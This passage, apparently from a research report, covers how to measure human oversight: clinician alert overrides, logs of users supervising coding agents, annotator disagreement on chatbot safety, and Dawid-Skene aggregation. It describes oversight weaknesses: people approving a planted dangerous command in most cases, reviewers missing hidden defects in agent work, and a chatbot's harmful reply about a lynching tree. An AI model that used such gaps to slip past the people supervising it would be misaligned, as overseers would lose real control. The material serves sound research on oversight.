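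These results make it hard to attribute all the differences between clinicians to stable personality. But Ancker and colleagues didn't measure caution or trust, and they found that profession did matter for drug alerts. Nurse practitioners were more than four times as likely as physicians to accept them, although both groups accepted fewer than 1%. The study also compared clinicians with one another, so it doesn't show that any one clinician accepted alerts less often on busier visits. Low acceptance could also lead to more reminders, rather than the reverse, because a reminder that nobody acts on may come back at the next visit.

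*Provider comments reveal barriers to EHR nudge effectiveness* (2026) compares individual visits, which brings it closer to the moment of decision. The odds that a clinician would act on a recommendation fell by roughly half with each additional alert during a visit. That fits the overload explanation, though visits with many alerts probably involve sicker patients, whose doctors have more urgent things to do.

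Override rates can also change while the software stays much the same. Cha, Jung and colleagues (2020), in *Temporal Change in Alert Override Rate*, followed 993 doctors across Samsung Medical Center for the first 18 months of a new system that had only minor updates. Override rates began to rise after about a year. Individual doctors' rates were on average 4.9 percentage points higher in the last six months than in the first twelve, and for a quarter of doctors the rise was at least 9.3 points. Newcomers can't explain the change, because the study included only doctors present throughout. Fatigue might explain it, since doctors who received more alerts had larger increases. But alerts also began to fire more often after the first year, so the orders that triggered them may have changed.

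Ancker and colleagues found no such decline in responses to six newly introduced reminders. MedGuard's acceptance rate did fall, from 72% to 51% within a year, but the number of doctors using it grew from 17 to 44 over the same period. The doctors who joined later may have been less willing to accept its suggestions from the start.

### Different clinicians, the same alerts

Researchers can remove differences in case mix by showing several clinicians the same alerts. *Simulated case management of home telemonitoring* (Cuba Gyllensten, Crundall-Goode and colleagues, 2017) used this approach with data from 91 people with heart failure who had taken daily measurements at home. Sixteen clinicians, mostly specialist nurses, decided whether each alert needed action. Eight reviewed alerts triggered by a weight gain of 2 kg in three days, four reviewed alerts based on longer weight trends, and four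 reviewed alerts based on the electrical resistance of the chest, which falls as fluid builds up.

The clinicians agreed only weakly about which alerts needed action, with a kappa of 0.33 for the simple rule and 0.31 for the advanced methods. The eight who used the simple rule acted on about half of the alerts on average. The published standard error implies a standard deviation of about 18 percentage points between them, so one might act on a third of the alerts and another on two-thirds. This is close to the 16 points among the outpatient clinicians, who each treated different patients. An estimate from eight people is rough, but the similarity suggests that a spread this large can arise without any difference in case mix.

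The clinicians' responses also cancelled most of the advantage of a better alert. According to earlier research, the chest measurements could flag 60% of coming deteriorations and the weight trends only 33%. But when a patient later deteriorated, the clinicians had responded with raised or high concern to 47% of the chest alerts and 79% of the weight-trend alerts. Cuba Gyllensten and colleagues multiplied the rates for the two steps and estimated that 27% of deteriorations would get a serious response with the chest measurements and 25% with the weight trends. These estimates are uncertain because there were only four clinicians per method. The clinicians also couldn't telephone the patients. Few were likely to have known the chest measurement beforehand, so practice might narrow the difference in their responses.

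Trials of machine-learning sepsis alerts can measure the combined effect of the alert and the clinicians directly from the care patients receive. *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine* (2026) describes a Thai trial in which an alert raised the share of sepsis patients who got antibiotics within an hour from 60.1% to 68.4%. Because this result depends partly on the clinicians, it could differ in a hospital whose staff respond more slowly.

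Comparing answered alerts with unanswered ones can mislead. *Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence in Intensive Care Medicine* cites a study of TREWS, a sepsis alert system, in which hospital mortality was 3.3 percentage points lower when clinicians acted on an alert within three hours than when they left it unaddressed. Clinicians chose which alerts to answer, and those who answered promptly may also have given better care in other ways.

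## Records of people supervising AI agents

A clinician who answers an alert makes one decision about one order, but a developer who supervises a coding agent may watch it edit files and run commands for half an hour, and can step in at any point. The agent's log can record whether the user approves an action before the agent takes it, refuses it, interrupts the agent while it works, or corrects the agent with a new instruction once it has stopped. An agent seems reliable if users often approve its actions and rarely refuse them, interrupt it or correct it.

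Users have more influence over these records than safety drivers have over takeover logs. A developer who turns off permission prompts will never refuse an action, however bad. Developers also write the agent's instructions, so the fault rate φ depends partly on how well they explain the task.

Much of their supervision also happens before or after the agent works. The developers in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) did little real-time monitoring. They set controls beforehand, planned the work with the agent and reviewed the results afterwards. Someone who has blocked dangerous commands in the settings may have no interventions on record, because the agent cannot run those commands.

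### Two signals from Claude Code

At the time of Anthropic's February 2026 study, Claude Code by default asked for permission before running commands or changing files, but users could let it approve its own actions for a whole session. Anthropic compared users by the number of sessions they had completed and counted how often they interrupted a turn, the stretch of work between the agent's starting and stopping.

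| | New users | Experienced users | Read as a reliability score |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Sessions with full auto-approval** | about 20% | over 40% | The agent is twice as good |
| **Turns that the user interrupts** | about 5% | about 9% | The agent is nearly twice as bad |

The two signals point in opposite directions, although both groups used the same product. Anthropic's explanation is that people change how they supervise as they gain experience. New users check each action in advance, so they rarely need to stop the agent midway, while experienced users let it run and step in when something goes wrong. A new user's refusal and an experienced user's interruption may therefore be responses to the same fault.

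Some arithmetic shows how much this explanation has to carry. Suppose people interrupt at one fixed rate when they approve actions manually and at another when they don't, and that both kinds of session have about the same number of turns. The shift towards auto-approval then produces the whole rise in interruptions only if the rates are 1% and 21%:

0.8 × 1% + 0.2 × 21% = 5%

0.6 × 1% + 0.4 × 21% = 9%

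A 21-fold difference is possible but steep, so something else probably contributes. Splitting the interruption rate by approval mode would test this directly.

*AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*, published by The Decoder, interprets the same figures differently, concluding that experienced users "don't intervene much more often" because even they leave more than 90% of turns alone. Whether four extra interruptions per hundred turns is a small difference depends on how many turns needed one. If the agent goes wrong in one turn in ten and nobody interrupts needlessly, new users catch half of the faults and experienced users catch nearly all. If it goes wrong in half of its turns, both groups miss most of the faults.

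The difference between new and experienced users may even reverse if interruptions are counted per action. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) found that each instruction led to about five actions in sessions with novices and 12 in sessions with experts. If the same averages held for new and experienced users, new users would interrupt once per 100 actions and experienced users 0.75 times. This is only an illustration, because that study rated people's knowledge of the task, not their time with the tool.

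### Harder tasks, lost users and new models

Experienced users may also interrupt more because they attempt harder work, as Anthropic acknowledges. In its February data, people interrupted more often as tasks became more complex. The agent stopped to ask questions more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. Each question gives the user a chance to correct the agent without interrupting it, so a developer could lower an agent's interruption rate just by making it ask more questions.

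Harder tasks sometimes get less supervision. Anthropic examined agents that other companies run on its models and found some human involvement in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks but only 67% on highly complex ones. A raw count of interventions could make the complex work look safer only because people supervised less of it.

The mix of tasks also changes over time. Between October 2025 and April 2026, the share of Claude Code sessions spent fixing broken code fell from 33% to 19%, while the estimated value of the average session rose by 27%. Such shifts could change the overall interruption rate even if the agent and its users stayed the same.

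Some of the difference between new and experienced users may come from users quitting. Suppose one newcomer in six auto-approves 45% of sessions and the other five auto-approve 15%, for an average of 20%. If only the first kind of user stays long enough to become experienced, the average rises to 45% even though no one has changed their habits.

The February comparison may confuse the effects of learning with differences in who keeps using the agent. It covers people who signed up after 19 September 2025, so anyone who reached 750 sessions by publication had averaged about five a day, which makes the experienced group unusually heavy users. There is also some evidence that struggling users give up more easily, at least within a session. In the later study, novices abandoned 19% of sessions that ran into trouble, compared with 5 to 7% for everyone else. Following the same accounts from their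 first session would separate learning from dropout.

New model versions are another possible cause. A user's 750th session comes later than their tenth, so it is more likely to involve a newer model. Better models could explain why experienced users approve more, but they would normally lead to fewer interruptions, and experienced users interrupt more. Anthropic notes that the length of the longest turns grew smoothly, from under 25 minutes to over 45, without jumping at each model release. This is evidence against a purely technical explanation of longer turns, but it doesn't settle why experienced users approve more.

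A sample that spans a model release would give a better test, because users' experience and the mix of tasks should change little over a few weeks. Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026) describes such a sample of about 250,000 Claude Code conversations from April and May 2026. Anthropic chose the period so that METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, could compare usage before and after a new model appeared. But Claude labels the conversations in such studies, and according to the appendix, it will find a problem in every conversation if the question requires one.

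### Fewer interventions inside Anthropic

Among Anthropic's own staff, the average number of human interventions per Claude Code session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025, while the success rate on the hardest tasks doubled. If staff had merely stopped checking the agent's work, one would not expect the agent to succeed more often.

The two measures aren't fully independent, however, because Claude judged each task's success from the session, and a user who objects less leaves fewer signs of failure. The success figure also covers only the hardest of four categories of task. A better agent is still the most likely main cause, because Anthropic released new models during those months and fewer objections alone would hardly double the success rate. The figures don't show how much of the 39% came from the agent and how much from its users' growing trust.

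These internal interventions are probably not the same as the interruptions in the public data. A typical session in the later study had about four turns. An interruption rate of 9% would therefore give roughly one interruption every three sessions, far below the internal figure of 5.4 per session. The internal count must include other kinds of human input or come from much longer sessions.

Anthropic's staff are also unusual overseers because they work for the company that makes the agent. When Anthropic surveyed 132 of its engineers and researchers in August 2025, some worried that relying on AI would make them less able to supervise it. If they lost that skill, they would also intervene less often.

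### Permission prompts

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accepted 93% of permission prompts. A later Anthropic article, *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), puts the figure at 97%. Anthropic doesn't explain how it calculated either figure, so the drop in refusals from 7% to 3% may reflect a change in the users or the method of counting rather than an improvement in the agent.

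People reject 39% of the plans an agent shows them, 13 times the rate at which they refuse individual actions. The same users can therefore seem easy or hard to satisfy depending on whether the software has them review plans or individual actions. The gap doesn't mean that plans are 13 times as faulty, because a plan leaves more room for differences of taste.

Anthropic tested how well people check individual prompts by hiring 1,053 professional testers for a coding study. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Of the testers, 143 (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

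When people refuse so few dangerous commands, the approval rate is almost useless as a measure of danger. Suppose people refuse 3% of harmless commands and 13.6% of dangerous ones. They would then refuse 3.0% of commands from an agent that never proposes a dangerous one, and 3.1% from an agent that proposes one dangerous command in every hundred.

On the same assumption, the testers' detection skill (d′) would be about 0.8 and their threshold (c) about 1.5. They would have had some ability to recognise danger but needed very strong evidence before refusing a command. The calculation is rough because the 3% comes from ordinary users and Anthropic doesn't report how often the testers refused harmless commands.

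The experiment may exaggerate how careless people are with their own projects, since the testers worked in an artificial environment where mistakes had no consequences for them. The decline over a session may also come from faster testers reaching more of the late prompts, rather than from fatigue. Anthropic also had a product to promote, as it published the results when it announced that an automated check, which blocked 89% of the same commands, would replace manual approval as the default for many users from August 2026. That change makes later figures hard to compare with the February study, because a session can now run without manual approval even if the user never decided to trust the agent.

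A log can show many checks even when the overseer missed the defect. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 people oversaw a coding agent whose work contained hidden defects. They ran tests and inspected outputs, but often not the ones that would have exposed the defect. Their confidence was about the same on every task, although their success at finding defects varied a good deal. Asking them how sure they were would not have shown which approvals to trust.

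### What users' expertise does to outcomes

One way to avoid these problems is to measure whether the work succeeded. Anthropic's study of expertise did this for about 400,000 Claude Code sessions by 235,000 people. Claude rated each user's knowledge of the task and judged whether the user had achieved the goal. A *verified success* also required hard evidence, such as passing tests or code the user had committed to the project.

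Sessions with novices reached verified success 15% of the time, compared with 28 to 33% for sessions with intermediate or more expert users. The sessions compared were matched on kind of work, estimated value, month, subject, and whether the user worked in software. The same product could therefore appear about twice as reliable with one group of users as with another. Most of the gain came between novice and intermediate users, so a company could get most of it without a team of experts. Sessions failed to achieve even part of the goal 23% of the time with novices and 8 or 9% of the time with the other users.

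Part of this gap may come from how Anthropic measured it. Claude rated users as more expert partly for what they asked the agent to verify, and people who ask for tests also create the evidence that verified success requires. Anthropic also suggests that managers, who had the highest rate of verified success among the occupations in coding sessions, may simply be more likely to confirm that they got what they wanted. But novices also did worse on the looser measure, which doesn't require such evidence, so the gap is unlikely to be entirely an artefact.

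Even a perfectly measured gap would reflect more than oversight. Experts may catch more of the agent's mistakes (raising h), but they may also cause fewer by giving it clearer instructions (lowering φ).

### Human review at a fixed reliability target

There is less evidence from outside Anthropic. Anthropic cites a 2025 study by Sarkar in which experienced developers were more likely to accept code written by agents, which fits the rise in auto-approval. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) cites a study of 86 agent systems in use, 68% of which run for at most ten steps before a person intervenes. Where the designers chose that limit, the number of interventions reflects their caution more than the agent's mistakes.

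The same paper, from November 2026, cites a study in which two AI systems with nearly equal accuracy needed very different amounts of human review. That study, *READY or Not* (Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), was led by the company Scale AI. It tested 16 systems on 750 questions about hospital records, such as whether a patient developed a kidney injury within 48 hours of a scan. Each system also stated how confident it was. A fixed rule accepted the answers above a certain confidence and sent the rest to a human reviewer. The researchers chose the cut-off on half of the cases and tested it on the other half.

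Without review, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 was right 72.8% of the time and Anthropic's Sonnet 5 72.5%. To meet a reliability target of 76%, humans had to review 39.2% of GPT-5.4's answers and 29.6% of Sonnet 5's. Sonnet 5's confidence predicted its mistakes better than GPT-5.4's did. The published figures imply that about 84% of Sonnet 5's answers not sent for review were right, compared with 78% for GPT-5.4.

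The size of the gap is uncertain because systems often state the same few confidence levels, so the rule can't always stop close to the target. With review, the two systems reached an estimated 82.8% and 85.6%, both well above the 76% target. In another pair with equal accuracy, the system whose confidence better predicted its correctness needed almost twice as much review. Chatrath and colleagues consider it fairer to compare systems across many targets than at a single one.

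Under a fixed rule, an overseer's caution doesn't affect which answers get reviewed, but overseers still differ in how well they correct the answers they receive. Chatrath and colleagues assumed, rather than measured, that reviewers would be right 90% of the time. By their calculation, GPT-5.4 meets the target only if its reviewers are right at least 80.5% of the time, while the threshold for Sonnet 5 is 67.7%. If reviewers were right 75% of the time, only Sonnet 5 would meet the target. Real reviewers could well fall short of 90%, because the rule sends them the cases that were hardest for the system, which may also be hard for people.

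## Many annotators judging the same items

The study of hospital-record questions relied on an assumed accuracy for its human reviewers. Giving several people the same outputs to judge at least shows how much reviewers differ. AI developers do this routinely when they hire annotators to label a model's answers as safe or unsafe. The annotators all see the same text, so the system can't be the cause when one calls it safe and another calls it unsafe. Takeover logs rarely allow this comparison because each event has one overseer. Annotation is less realistic, though, because annotators usually read at their own pace and don't have to intervene while a car is moving.

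### Measuring agreement

*Percentage agreement* is the share of items to which two raters give the same label. It can be high for poor reasons. If two people each call 95% of outputs safe at random, they will agree about 90% of the time. *Cohen's kappa* corrects for this:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the observed agreement and pₑ is the agreement expected by chance, given how often each rater uses each label.

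A study of small AI agents gives a case to work by hand. The agents handled simple office requests and often asked needless questions. Zavattari, Tommasi and Prencipe (2026), in *Human Interventions as Labels*, used a fixed rule to decide when a supervisor should step in, then had a human annotator judge 60 episodes blind. Their published figures fit only one table of verdicts:

| | Rule: intervene | Rule: leave alone |
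|---|---|---|
| **Annotator: intervene** | 14 | 2 |
| **Annotator: leave alone** | 3 | 41 |

The annotator and the rule agreed on 55 of 60 episodes, so observed agreement, pₒ, is 0.917. The annotator intervened in 16 episodes and the rule in 17. By chance, both would intervene in (16/60) × (17/60) = 7.6% of episodes and neither would intervene in (44/60) × (43/60) = 52.6%, so chance agreement, pₑ, is 0.601. Kappa is therefore (0.917 − 0.601) / (1 − 0.601), or 0.79.

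The annotator then confirmed that in three of the verdicts they had pressed "n" by mistake when they meant "y". With those corrected, the bottom left cell is empty and kappa is 0.92. Measured against the rule, the annotator's hit rate rises from 82% to 100%. Anyone reading the uncorrected log would have thought the annotator missed almost one fault in five, when the annotator had recognised every one. Rechecking can also inflate agreement, because if researchers recheck only the disagreements, kappa can only go up.

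*Krippendorff's alpha* works with any number of raters, with missing ratings and with graded scales:

α = 1 − Dₒ / Dₑ

Dₒ is the average disagreement between ratings of the same item, and Dₑ is the average disagreement between ratings drawn at random from the whole pool. An alpha of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means that ratings of the same item differ, on average, as much as ratings drawn at random do.

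Alpha counts a difference in strictness as disagreement. Suppose one rater scores three items 1, 2 and 3, and another scores them 3, 4 and 5. They rank the items identically, but with squared differences, Dₒ and Dₑ are both 4, so alpha is 0. In *Too Late to Prune* (2026), a study of creative proposals, four raters scored all 148 submissions. Their average scores ranged from 3.05 to 5.36, and alpha was close to zero. Yet their scores for the teams correlated at 0.35 to 0.55, so they partly agreed about which teams had done better. The differences in strictness cancelled out when teams were compared, because every rater scored every submission.

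A low alpha can therefore come from different thresholds, different opinions about particular items, or carelessness, and the coefficient alone doesn't distinguish them. The same is true of the kappa of 0.33 among clinicians who reviewed home-monitoring alerts.

### How the unsafe share moves with the raters

Most annotation projects use three to five raters per conversation, which is too few to study the raters themselves. *DICES Dataset* (Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues, 2023) describes two sets of conversations with far more raters. In the smaller, 123 Americans each judged all 350 conversations between a chatbot and people trying to provoke it into unsafe answers. The larger has 990 conversations with 60 to 70 ratings each, from raters in India and the United States. Raters answered questions about harm, bias, misinformation and so on, and a conversation counted as unsafe if they answered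 "yes" to any of them.

In the smaller set, after 19 unreliable raters were removed, 33% of ratings were "unsafe", just over 60% were "safe" and the rest were "unsure". A trust and safety expert had also labelled each conversation. The expert disagreed with the crowd's majority on 34% of conversations. Only the expert said "unsafe" on 30% of conversations, and only the crowd's majority did on 4%. Using the expert's labels instead of the majority's would therefore raise the share of conversations labelled "unsafe" by 26 percentage points, with no change to the chatbot.

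In one especially divisive conversation among these, a user writes "let's look for the lynching tree", and the chatbot cheerfully replies that it will be there when the user returns. Homan, Serapio-García and colleagues (2023) report in *Intersectionality in Conversational AI Safety* that 36% of the 25 White raters called this unsafe, compared with 70% of the 23 Black raters. A majority vote would therefore have passed or failed the reply depending on which group voted.

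The gap is not typical. Across all the conversations, Homan and colleagues found no clear effect of race or gender alone, although some combinations, such as being South Asian and a woman, made a difference.

Rastogi, Teh and colleagues (2025), in *Whose View of Safety?*, extended the approach to AI-generated images with a dataset called DIVE. It contains 1,000 images, with the prompts that produced them, and ratings from 637 people across 30 combinations of age, gender and ethnicity. Each image has between 20 and just over 30 ratings. Differences between groups were again modest on average. A randomly chosen woman has a 55% chance of giving a higher harm score than a randomly chosen man, where 50% would mean no difference. For a Black rater compared with a White rater, the figure is 57%.

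Existing safety checks disagreed more visibly on the same images. Raters trained in a safety policy called 24% of them unsafe, and two automatic classifiers, ShieldGemma and LlavaGuard, flagged 25% and 34%. Two checks can flag similar shares of images, as the raters and ShieldGemma did, while flagging largely different ones. All three checks agreed on 60% of the images, passing 51% and rejecting 9%, and the verdict on the other 40% depended on which check was used.

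Individual annotators disagree a great deal in both datasets. *Modeling Annotator Disagreement with Demographic-Aware Experts and Synthetic Perspectives* (2025) gives an alpha of 0.24 for DICES, and Rastogi and colleagues report the same reliability for DIVE. So two ratings of the same DICES conversation differ about three-quarters as much as two ratings picked at random. Disagreement is probably lower on everyday material, because the DICES conversations were deliberately provocative and Rastogi and colleagues favoured images for DIVE that had split earlier raters.

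*Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (2026) found that pairs of language models used as annotators also gave conflicting labels to 10–20% of samples from BeaverTails, a collection of safety-labelled answers. Earlier work found that models disagree less than people on such tasks, so hiring a different set of people would probably change even more labels.

### Dividing the variance

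*Generalizability theory*, a method from educational testing, splits the spread in a set of ratings into its sources. When several raters judge the same items, it separates three parts:

total variance = item + rater + (rater-by-item and chance)

The item part reflects real differences between the outputs. The rater part reflects overall strictness, much like the threshold of a cautious or relaxed overseer. The last part includes both slips and raters' opinions about particular items, such as when a rater is lenient in general but strict about racial insults. Separating slips from opinions requires the same person to judge the same item twice.

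For human ratings of how appropriately language learners phrase things, *How many prompts, models, and runs?* (2026) reports a variance of 0.871 for items, 0.145 for raters and 0.391 for the rest. For DICES, Homan and colleagues fitted a model with separate effects for each rater and conversation, and their published estimates can be converted into shares of variance for the same three components.

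| | Item | Rater | Rater-by-item and chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Language learners' replies** | 62% | 10% | 28% |
| **Chatbot safety (DICES)** | 32% | 28% | 40% |

The rows aren't strictly comparable, because the second describes an underlying scale of perceived danger rather than the labels themselves. Still, a single safety rating depends almost as much on the annotator as on the conversation.

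By the same model's estimates, a rater of average strictness would call about 24% of the conversations unsafe. A rater one standard deviation stricter would call 47% unsafe, and one standard deviation more lenient, only 9%. Across all raters, the share called unsafe has a standard deviation of about 18 percentage points, similar to the 16 points among the outpatient clinicians who overrode prescribing alerts.

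If the same three people judged every conversation, their average share would typically differ from the whole pool's by about ten points, no matter how many conversations they judged. With a hundred raters, the difference would be about two points.

Published reliability figures can hide this problem. *How many prompts, models, and runs?* reports a reliability of 0.69 for one rater and 0.87 for the average of three. These coefficients measure how well the raters rank the items, so they leave out strictness, which shifts all of a rater's scores equally. Someone who wants an absolute figure, such as the share of answers that are unsafe, has to include strictness. Doing so with the same variances lowers the coefficients to 0.62 and 0.83.

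A *many-facet Rasch model* estimates each rater's strictness directly. Sachdeva and Boudol (2026), in *Rating the Raters*, explain it with hate speech, where raters answer several graded questions about each comment:

log(pₖ / pₖ₋₁) = θ − δ − λ − τₖ

The left side is the log-odds that a rater chooses answer k over the next milder one. θ is the comment's hatefulness, δ the difficulty of the question, λ the rater's bar for calling something hateful, and τₖ the extra step needed to reach answer k. If a rater with an average bar is equally likely to choose either answer, a rater whose λ is one unit higher will choose the more hateful answer 27% of the time.

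The model can separate λ from θ only because annotators overlap. If each comment had a single annotator, a high rating could come from either a hateful comment or a touchy annotator, and the model couldn't tell which. The Measuring Hate Speech corpus, which Sachdeva and Boudol use, has 50,070 comments and 11,143 annotators. Most of those annotators would have had no comments in common by chance, so the corpus's measurement scale relies on 70 reference comments with more than 200 annotations each.

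These models usually assume that a rater is equally strict about every subject, which the lynching example contradicts. *Dynamic Extended Generalized Many-Facet Rasch Model* (2026) points out that they also tend to assume a rater's strictness stays the same from the first item to the last. But strictness can drift over time, just as drivers and clinicians change with experience.

Annotators can also agree closely when the rating scale doesn't work properly. Nine language models reached an alpha of 0.758 on the corpus's question about violence, but Sachdeva and Boudol found that the models' answer steps were out of order, so a higher answer did not reliably mean more violent content.

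### The Dawid-Skene algorithm

Often the aim is to recover one correct label per item from raters of unequal quality. Philip Dawid and Allan Skene published a method for this in 1979. It estimates the labels and the raters' error rates together, although nobody knows either at the start:

1. Give each item the label that most raters chose.
2. Treat those labels as true, and calculate each rater's hit rate and false-alarm rate, along with the share of unsafe items.
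3. Use these rates to calculate the probability that each item is unsafe, giving more weight to votes that distinguish unsafe items well.
4. Recalculate the rates using these probabilities, and repeat until the numbers stop changing.

Suppose Ana, Ben and Cleo judge 200 conversations, 100 of which are truly unsafe. Ana and Ben each flag 80% of the unsafe conversations and 10% of the safe ones. Cleo is more lenient and flags 25% of the unsafe conversations and none of the safe ones. If their mistakes are independent, we get the following votes.

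| Who says "unsafe" | Conversations | Truly unsafe | Majority label | Final probability of "unsafe" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three | 16 | 16 | Unsafe | 100% |
| Ana and Ben | 49 | 48 | Unsafe | 98% |
| Cleo and one other | 8 | 8 | Unsafe | 100% |
| Only Ana or only Ben | 42 | 24 | Safe | 57% |
| Only Cleo | 1 | 1 | Safe | 100% |
| Nobody | 84 | 3 | Safe | 4% |

The algorithm uses only the votes, not the third column. The majority calls 73 conversations unsafe, or 36.5%. Measured against those labels, Ana and Ben each have a hit rate of 95% and a false-alarm rate of 17%, while Cleo's rates are 33% and 1%. These first estimates are wrong because the majority labels contain errors, but they already show that Cleo seldom says "unsafe".

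Suppose only Ana flagged a conversation. The odds that it is unsafe start at 73 to 127, or 0.57. Ana's vote multiplies them by 0.945/0.165, because she flags 94.5% of the apparently unsafe conversations and 16.5% of the apparently safe ones. Ben's "safe" vote multiplies them by 0.055/0.835. Cleo's "safe" vote lowers them less, by a factor of 0.671/0.992, because she votes "safe" on most conversations. The final odds are 0.15, a probability of 13%.

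That isn't yet enough to change the label, but it changes the next estimates. The algorithm gives Ana partial credit for catching an unsafe conversation, her estimated false-alarm rate eventually falls, and the probability rises. After many rounds, the probability settles at 57%, and the algorithm has recovered the true error rates of all three raters. The estimated share of unsafe conversations rises from 36.5% to the correct 50%.

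The individual labels improve less. The majority vote mislabels 29 conversations, and the final labels still mislabel 22, because 18 of the 42 conversations that only Ana or only Ben flagged are in fact safe. For a safety score, the corrected total is more useful than the individual labels. Real votes never match the model as exactly as they do in this example, and a small sample can leave the error rates very uncertain.

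### Shared blind spots

The algorithm assumes that raters err independently once we know the true label. Suppose we add ten conversations containing a coded insult that Ana, Ben and Cleo don't recognise. All three say "safe", and the algorithm treats their agreement as strong evidence that the conversations are safe. If a fourth rater, Dora, does recognise the insult, the algorithm will count her ten correct verdicts as false alarms and give her verdicts less weight on other conversations. Adding more raters who miss the insult would raise the probability it assigns to the wrong label.

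*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested nine language models from seven families as raters. The models decided whether one sentence follows from another, and the majority answer of 100 human annotators was treated as correct. All nine models were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, but fewer than one such item would be expected if their errors were independent. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.39, so by the design-effect formula the nine votes were worth about 2.2 independent ones. A simple majority of the models was right on 72.0% of items, and Dawid-Skene aggregation was right on 70.7%.

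People also share blind spots, though apparently fewer. Kohli estimates that ten human annotators are worth 4.0 to 5.8 independent votes on such items. The estimate is rough because it treats the annotators as interchangeable.

Shared errors can also make one of two systems look better when it isn't. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) found that in up to 28% of their comparisons, one system looked significantly better only if the analysis ignored the overlap in the judges' mistakes.

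Newer methods model the overlap. *JABER* (2026), for instance, allows for two explanations of agreement as judgments come in, either that the label is correct or that the judges share a bias. But votes alone can't reveal a mistake that every rater makes. *AGORA* (2026) presents an alternative to Dawid-Skene that needs far fewer items, but acknowledges that its results inherit any bias common to all the judges. Hossain and colleagues recommend checking the judges against a small set of trusted examples, which requires answers from outside the panel.

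### Disagreement as error or as information

The Dawid-Skene model assumes that each item has one true label and that any other label is an error. This is reasonable for many tasks, since annotators can disagree because one of them pressed the wrong key or gave every conversation the same rating, rather than because they hold different opinions.

Lora Aroyo and Chris Welty's 2015 article *Truth Is a Lie* challenged the assumption that each item has one true label. Their CrowdTruth approach treats a rating as depending jointly on the rater, the content and the question. Later *perspectivist* work also treats disagreement as information about how people differ, which a majority vote discards. Aroyo and colleagues took this view when designing the DICES dataset. They describe differences between raters as diversity and reject the assumption that analysts should remove them by default.

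The main evidence for this view is that people of similar backgrounds sometimes agree with one another more than with everybody else, which careless errors alone would not cause. In DIVE, Black raters aged 18 to 27 agreed with one another nearly 1.4 times as much as they agreed with other raters. Most other groups had ratios close to 1, however, so demographic background explains only part of the disagreement. *Quantifying the Salience of Geo-Cultural Values for Pluralistic Safety Alignment* (2026) cites research in which moral values or a rater's individual habits predicted safety labels better than broad demographic groups did.

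Perspectivists still have to decide which disagreement to discard. The smaller DICES set excludes 19 of its original 123 raters, partly for working suspiciously fast. Homan and colleagues also list unusually frequent disagreement with other raters as a warning sign, although they inspected each person's answers before excluding anyone. That sign alone would flag both careless raters and sincere dissenters. Aroyo and colleagues admit that they need better ways to tell sincere beliefs from noise. Asking people to judge some items again after a delay would help, since they should usually repeat a considered opinion but not a slip.

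The two positions lead to different safety scores. If disagreement is error, an AI system has one fault rate, which the analyst should estimate by correcting for each rater's mistakes and report with a margin of error. Adding good raters brings the estimate closer to the truth. If disagreement reflects values, a larger panel only gives a more precise estimate of the views of the population it was drawn from. The analyst then has to state whose standard the score uses, for example "unsafe according to our policy experts" or "unsafe according to most American adults", and should report how much groups differ.

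For factual matters, such as whether a command deletes a user's files, it is better to start by treating disagreement as rater error. For insults and stereotypes, a single figure is incomplete without a named standard, and running Dawid-Skene on the votes can count a minority's objections toward those raters' estimated false-alarm rate. In the DICES conversations, choosing between the expert and the crowd as the standard changes the result by 26 points. A developer could therefore make a chatbot look much safer by changing the standard between two versions, even if every rater worked carefully.

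## Cases assigned to overseers at random

When each case has only one overseer, assigning cases at random is the best alternative to having several people judge the same cases. If a company picks each trip's supervising driver at random, then over enough trips every driver meets about the same mix of junctions, weather and software faults. The fault rate φ is then the same for all drivers, so lasting differences between their intervention rates must come from their hit rates and false-alarm rates.

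Random assignment alone doesn't show whether a driver who takes over often is cautious or unskilled. We also need to know how many faults each driver missed. A large study of radiologists had both kinds of information.

### Pneumonia in 4.7 million X-rays

Chan, Gentzkow and Yu (2021), in *Selection with Variation in Diagnostic Skill*, examined how radiologists at the US Veterans Health Administration read chest X-rays from emergency departments. Their task has the same structure as supervising an AI system, with pneumonia as the fault and a diagnosis as the intervention. The data cover October 1999 to September 2015 at 104 sites. After exclusions, they include 4,663,840 X-rays and 3,199 radiologists.

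An X-ray normally went to whichever radiologist was on call, so chance largely decided which of the radiologists working at the same place and time read it. Chan and colleagues tested this with 77 characteristics of the patients and their X-ray orders. These characteristics strongly predicted whether a patient would be diagnosed with pneumonia, but hardly predicted whether the patient's radiologist diagnosed pneumonia often. At 44 of the sites, the radiologists' patients did not differ significantly in age, and they were also well matched on the other characteristics.

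Untreated pneumonia eventually produces clear symptoms, so Chan and colleagues could find missed cases. They counted a miss when a patient left without a diagnosis and received one between 12 hours and ten days later. Their *miss rate*, φ(1 − h) in this report's notation, is the share of all a radiologist's patients who go home with undiagnosed pneumonia. This method leaves out patients who don't return to a veterans' facility and can include patients who developed pneumonia only after the X-ray. Chan and colleagues adjusted for the later cases, and their main results held when they included only patients who relied heavily on the veterans' system.

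Moving a patient from a radiologist at the 10th percentile of diagnosis rates to one at the 90th would raise the chance of a pneumonia diagnosis from 8.9% to 12.3%. When radiologists are ranked by miss rate instead, the same move would raise the chance of a missed pneumonia from 0.2% to 1.8%.

Radiologists who diagnosed pneumonia in more patients also missed more cases. If these radiologists differed only in caution, those who diagnosed more patients would miss fewer cases, because each extra diagnosis would either catch a pneumonia that would otherwise go untreated or be unnecessary.

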